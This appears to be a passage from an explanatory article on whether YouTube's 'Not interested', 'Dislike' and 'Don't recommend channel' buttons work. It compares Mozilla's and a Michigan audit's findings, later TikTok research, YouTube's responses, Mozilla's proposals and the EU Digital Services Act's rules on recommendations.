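The studies also defined unwanted videos differently. For the sock puppets, any video from a left-wing channel counted as left-wing, even if it was about something else. Mozilla's assessors compared individual videos, and Mozilla admitted that it could not describe exactly what it meant by "similar". A broad topic puts "Don't recommend channel" at a disadvantage, because blocking one channel leaves others on the same topic. Mozilla's narrower comparison favours the button, but it still came first without the pairs of videos from the same channel, so the definitions can explain only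 part of the reversal.

Timing seems less important. The average sock puppet finished in under six hours, including the viewing, and the researchers checked its recommendations right after the last attempt. Mozilla followed people for up to seven months. If "Not interested" wore off gradually, Mozilla should have seen a stronger effect in the first week than later, but it saw no significant change. Neither study would have detected the effect wearing off within a day or two.

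### Later evidence from TikTok

No later audit appears to have repeated the comparison on YouTube. The most useful evidence since then is *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which tested TikTok's "Not Interested" button. The Northeastern University team trained sock puppet accounts to receive videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting. They then copied each account by replaying its viewing record to TikTok's servers, so that they could make accounts with the same history behave differently over the next 200 videos.

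In a first test, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching cooking videos, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that pressed "Not Interested" on each one. Pressing the button brought the feed close to that of an account with no history. Those accounts had watched each cooking video before pressing it, so TikTok gave the button press more weight than the viewing just before it.

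This result resembles the Michigan one because a similar button, on another platform, removed most of a topic when an account used it persistently. The team then ran 15 longer trials, five per topic, and pressing the button worked better than skipping in ten of them. The team did not compare a few presses with many, so the result supports the explanation about repetition without proving it. A more direct test would have some sock puppets press "Not interested" five times and others 40 times, all with mixed viewing histories.

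Kaplan and colleagues tested whether watching a rejected topic brings it back. After rejecting a topic for 200 videos, some accounts started watching it again, while identical accounts kept rejecting it. The researchers counted the topic as returning if an account then received significantly more of it than its twin. It returned in five of 15 trials for accounts that had pressed "Not Interested" and in 11 of 15 for those that had only skipped. Watching can therefore override earlier presses, at least on TikTok, though the researchers did not detect this in most of the trials with presses. They did not test blocking a channel, so it is a guess that blocks would withstand renewed viewing better.

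The team warns that real users may be less persistent than its accounts and have more varied interests. It adds that a button can have a statistically significant effect and still disappoint users. This plausibly explains why the sock puppets ended up with clean homepages while people in Mozilla's survey complained.

The conflict between instructions and later viewing also affects newer controls. In October 2026, Facebook announced that users could describe in their own words what they want to see, but Meta combines those instructions with its existing signals. In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) asks what happens when the two conflict.

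Findings about recommendation systems can also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reported that earlier results about TikTok reproduced poorly and held only for a short time. Both rankings describe YouTube's system as it was in 2022, and YouTube may have changed how it handles any of the four controls since then.

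## YouTube's replies and what the findings say about stated preferences

YouTube spokesperson Elena Hernandez responded to the 2022 experiment in Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*. She said users can block a video or channel from their recommendations, but the controls are not meant to remove a whole subject or point of view because YouTube fears this could leave people in echo chambers. She also said it was difficult to learn much from Mozilla's report because it ignored how YouTube's systems work. Her statement included no YouTube figures on how well the buttons work.

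YouTube's complaint that Mozilla ignored how the system works is a weak objection to a randomised experiment. Mozilla could measure what changes when YouTube receives a signal without knowing how the software handles it, just as doctors can test a drug before anyone understands how it acts. The complaint is a stronger objection to Mozilla's definition of a bad recommendation, because calling a button a failure requires some idea of what it is meant to do. But YouTube publishes little about that, and it could run the same experiment on far more people than Mozilla could recruit.

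The worry about echo chambers is reasonable for politics. Someone who is tired of one commentator might press a button and unknowingly lose half of the political spectrum. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) found some support for this worry in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, which compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with one based on which posts people said they wanted to see. Ranking by stated preference reduced angry and partisan posts, but it risked showing people more of what they already agreed with. They also found that users did not prefer the political posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for them, so engagement was a poor guide too.

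The worry about echo chambers is much harder to take seriously outside politics. One of Mozilla's participants rejected a list of horror film endings and then received a list of horror film openings from the same channel. Filtering out horror clips would not put anyone in an echo chamber. In any case, persistent use of "Not interested" came close to filtering out whole topics in the Michigan audit.

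### The argument over data

Hernandez also said that YouTube welcomes academic research and had recently expanded access to its data through its Researcher Program. Mozilla had already written in its recommendations that, as far as it could tell, the programme offered the same data as YouTube's public API (the interface through which outside software requests information) but let researchers make more requests. This would have saved Mozilla time in collecting video titles and descriptions. But the study also depended on knowing what people watched, what YouTube recommended to them and how they responded, which the programme would not have shown.

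Mozilla could not have joined anyway, because the programme was for accredited academic institutions. YouTube still defines a qualified researcher as a student, research employee or faculty member at an accredited higher-education institution, and describes the data it offers as video metadata. Mozilla therefore had the stronger argument. An outside group that wanted to test the buttons in 2022 had to recruit volunteers or build fake accounts.

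### What a button press means

Mozilla's case that YouTube fails to honour stated preferences has four steps:

1. Someone who presses one of the buttons is saying that they don't want similar videos.
2. YouTube offers the buttons as a way to manage recommendations.
3. YouTube goes on recommending similar videos.
4. YouTube therefore doesn't honour what the person said they wanted.

YouTube clearly offers controls for managing recommendations. *YouTube’s ‘dislike’ button doesn’t stop you from seeing videos you don’t want* (Lodewick, 2022) quotes the site's help page at the time, which listed removing videos from watch history among "several ways to influence these recommendations". The experiment showed that people who use the controls still get similar videos, although fewer of them. The main disagreement is about what people mean when they press a button.

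Participants in the experiment pressed a button labelled "Stop Recommending". Mozilla wrote in the extension's Firefox add-on store listing that this would tell YouTube that users didn't want "that type of video in the future". Participants probably did mean to reject a type of video, but YouTube received something narrower, such as a dislike of one video or a request to leave out one channel. It is unfair to blame YouTube for ignoring a wish that participants expressed in full only to Mozilla's extension. The experiment is strong evidence about what the four signals do, but it doesn't show that YouTube disregards people's wishes unless those who press YouTube's own buttons also mean to reject a type of video.

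Numerous respondents to Mozilla's survey said they wanted to block certain kinds of channels and videos. Those who complained of near-identical videos from other channels had evidently expected the controls to do more than remove one channel. Mozilla calls this mismatch an "expectation gap" and attributes it to a lack of clear information about what each control does. The respondents were not typical users, however, and Mozilla assumed that many had signed up because they had feelings about YouTube to express.

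YouTube's current help pages support both readings. *Remove recommended content from Home* lists "Not interested" under the instructions for removing a recommended video, which fits Hernandez's account. But on its main help page, YouTube presents the same button as a way to tune recommendations "to be more relevant to you and your interests", which would be an odd description of a button that affected only one video. YouTube also says that removing a video from watch history may reduce similar recommendations, so it accepts that at least one of the controls is supposed to affect similar videos.

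Whether YouTube does what users ask therefore depends on which button they press. "Don't recommend channel" is the clearest case. According to 9to5Google, YouTube introduced it in 2019 so that users would no longer see the channel's videos among their suggestions. That promise doesn't cover similar videos from other channels, but a video from the rejected channel usually breaks it, and Mozilla found that a few still got through. This failure is small, but it is the study's best evidence that YouTube doesn't fully do what users ask, because identifying it doesn't require judging whether two videos are similar.

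"Not interested" is less clear. A reasonable person would expect it to remove the video and make similar ones less common, but not to remove a whole subject after one press. By that standard the 11% Mozilla measured is disappointing, though YouTube did not ignore the button. "Dislike" is vaguer still, since people may use it to tell a creator that a video was badly made or that they disagree with it.

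Hernandez's claim that users can block an individual video remains untested. Mozilla broke its results down by channel, page and time, but did not report how often the same video was recommended again. One participant was recommended the cookie dough video again, but the extension had removed it from that person's watch history, which YouTube doesn't describe as a block.

### When people watch what they have rejected

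A person can tell YouTube they aren't interested in celebrity gossip and then watch an hour of it. YouTube might reasonably conclude that the person has changed their mind, but they might have clicked out of boredom and still want the gossip off their homepage.

One participant in Mozilla's research said they avoided "guilty pleasure" videos altogether so as not to get more of them in their main recommendations. Another said they logged out to watch Super Bowl commercials that other people had suggested, then logged back in. Some participants who saw unwanted videos return blamed themselves for accidentally clicking on clickbait.

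The person with the guilty pleasure did want to watch those videos, at least sometimes, so YouTube would not have been wrong to infer an interest. But they objected to being offered the videos every day. Pressing a button can express that objection in a way that watch history can't, which is a good reason to give a press more weight than a few minutes of viewing.

How the person reached the video matters too. *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (2021) reported a survey of 120 American users, who said that recommendations and autoplay mostly made them feel less in control of their time on YouTube, while search and playlists made them feel more in control. If someone asks YouTube not to recommend gossip and later searches for it, the search is good evidence that they have changed their mind. A click on gossip that YouTube has put back on their homepage is much weaker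 evidence, because it happened only after YouTube had set the request aside, and using it to justify that decision would be circular.

Mozilla's published results don't separate people who sought out a subject they had rejected from people who clicked on it when YouTube offered it again, so the results can't show how many of the remaining bad recommendations were fair.

### Whether weak buttons show that engagement comes first

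Mozilla drew a much stronger conclusion from its experiment, writing that YouTube "is not really that interested in hearing what its users really want" and prefers methods that drive engagement. Becca Ricks, who co-wrote the report, was milder in Engadget's *YouTube’s ‘dislike’ barely works, according to new study on recommendations*. She called it "a little bit of a paternalistic way to operate" to infer preferences from behaviour when YouTube could ask people what they want.

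The experiment can't establish the stronger claim. Mozilla observed which recommendations followed a button press, not what the software was designed to achieve, and it admits in the same chapter that it doesn't know how YouTube handles the feedback. The Michigan audit didn't observe this either. If YouTube put watch time ahead of people's wishes, the button would probably have little effect, but there are more innocent explanations for a weak button. One press gives the software little information. If someone rejects a clip of a comedian discussing football, the problem could be the comedian, football or the length of the video. YouTube may also be cautious about removing things people like, or may have neglected a feature that few people use.

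YouTube's satisfaction surveys are some evidence against Mozilla's conclusion. YouTube says it uses people's ratings to decide which watch time counts as valued, so it doesn't optimise for viewing alone. But the surveys don't resolve the complaint about the buttons. They help YouTube predict what viewers in general will value, and it could do that very well while still handling badly the requests individuals make about their own recommendations when they press a button.

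Internal tests of a stronger "Not interested" button could settle the matter, but no results from such tests are public. If YouTube found that a stronger button made users happier but led them to watch less, and kept the weak one anyway, Mozilla would be right. If the stronger button removed videos people enjoyed and lowered their ratings, YouTube would have had a good reason to keep the weak one.

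### What Mozilla asked for

Mozilla proposed that YouTube explain what each control does where people use it. A button could be labelled "Block future recommendations on this topic" instead of "I don't like this recommendation". For "Don't recommend channel", Mozilla drafted a notice saying that the button would reliably reduce recommendations from the channel, but that videos from similar channels might still appear. Of Mozilla's proposals, this one would take the least work and is probably the most useful, because it would largely settle what pressing a button should do and let anyone check whether the controls did what YouTube said.

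Mozilla also wanted people to be able to exclude keywords, types of content and particular accounts. Users could then state directly what they don't want to see, which the present buttons convey poorly. But keywords are crude. Someone who blocked "vaccine" to avoid conspiracy theories would also lose doctors' advice about vaccines. These exclusions carry a greater risk of echo chambers than the existing buttons do, but a person who types in a topic to avoid at least knows what they are giving up, and could reverse the choice if YouTube displayed the list.

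The most ambitious proposal was to treat user feedback as "the most important signal, above watch time or engagement". This seems unlikely to work as a ranking method, because people press buttons on only a small fraction of videos and YouTube has to rank the rest too. It makes more sense as a limit on the ranking. YouTube could still predict what people will watch or value, but a clear rejection would override the prediction until the user withdrew it.

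Mozilla asked that researchers get better access to data and tools that simulate how recommendations respond to different actions, which would have let it test the controls without volunteers. It also asked lawmakers to protect people who do this kind of research in the public interest. Its example was New York University's Ad Observatory, which collected data from volunteers on Facebook until Facebook cut off its access.

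### How the controls have changed

Users still can't tell YouTube to exclude a topic or keyword from the standard homepage. The closest option, "Show fewer Shorts", reduces a whole format. YouTube also lets people clear their past "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" feedback. This weakens the case against giving such buttons a strong effect, since a user who regrets a rejection can undo it. According to PPC Land, YouTube published an FAQ in March 2026 on the tools viewers already had, at a time of what the company called "heightened scrutiny" of its recommendations.

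The bigger change is the custom feed, which users create by typing a request. YouTube began testing it in November 2025 and extended it in May 2026 to signed-in users in the United States with the site set to English. Social Media Today reported that a later update allowed up to eight feeds at once and replaced the topic buttons at the top of the mobile homepage.

YouTube's custom feed partly meets Mozilla's proposal that people should be able to specify their interests in advance. It does less for people who want to avoid something, and YouTube still infers users' interests from their activity. They must have both watch history and search history switched on to use the feed. YouTube adds the videos they watch there to their ordinary history, so someone who requests true crime one evening may find more of it on the main homepage the next day. One early user, however, complained that the feed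 took too little account of their history and was full of irrelevant videos.

YouTube said it designed the feature to give people "more control over your suggested content", as 9to5Google reported, and did not mention Mozilla. Mozilla does claim some influence over earlier changes, saying in its listing for RegretsReporter that the 2021 study led YouTube to change its algorithm and publish more about how it works. The listing doesn't identify the changes, and the claim is about the study of regrets, not the experiment on the buttons.

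### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to YouTube since August 2023, requires some of the openness that Mozilla wanted. Three of its articles concern recommendations.

Article 27 requires platforms to explain in plain language the main criteria their recommendation systems use, why some matter more than others, and what options users have to change them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering recommendations, users must be able to switch between them easily. Mozilla hoped for more, citing a passage in the law's preamble that says users should be able to influence how platforms present information to them. The article itself requires platforms to describe whatever options they have, but it doesn't require a "Not interested" button or set a standard for how well one should work.

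Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests. This helps people who want no personalisation, but not people who like most of their recommendations and want to get rid of one subject.

Paragraph 12 of Article 40 gives eligible researchers, including those at nonprofit organisations, access to data that is already public on a platform. In *A win for data access*, Mozilla credited this paragraph, along with the volunteers who had donated data through RegretsReporter, with making YouTube open its data to civil society researchers. YouTube's *Program Terms & Conditions* now admit institutions that the law entitles to access, as well as universities. But a person's homepage isn't public, so paragraph 12 would not have supplied what Mozilla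 needed for its experiment. Paragraph 4 is more promising because it lets vetted researchers apply for non-public data if they are studying "systemic risks", such as harm to public health or to children. The detailed rules for applications took effect in October 2025. A study of the buttons might qualify if researchers could connect it to such a risk.

As part of its enforcement on recommendations, the European Commission formally asked YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok in October 2024 for information about how their recommendation systems work and what risks they create. Such a request doesn't accuse a company of breaking the law. The Commission went further with TikTok in November 2026, when it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's recommendations breach the DSA by drawing users into "rabbit holes" (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). TikTok can still contest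 that view, and it doesn't settle anything about YouTube's buttons.

### What became of RegretsReporter

Mozilla's extension was still listed online in May 2025, after the experiment had ended. The listing included an invitation to donate data, but this doesn't show that anyone at Mozilla was analysing the data. People could also use the "Stop Recommending" button without joining the research. For those who did, the extension sent YouTube a "Dislike" during the experiment, which Mozilla found to be one of the two weakest signals.
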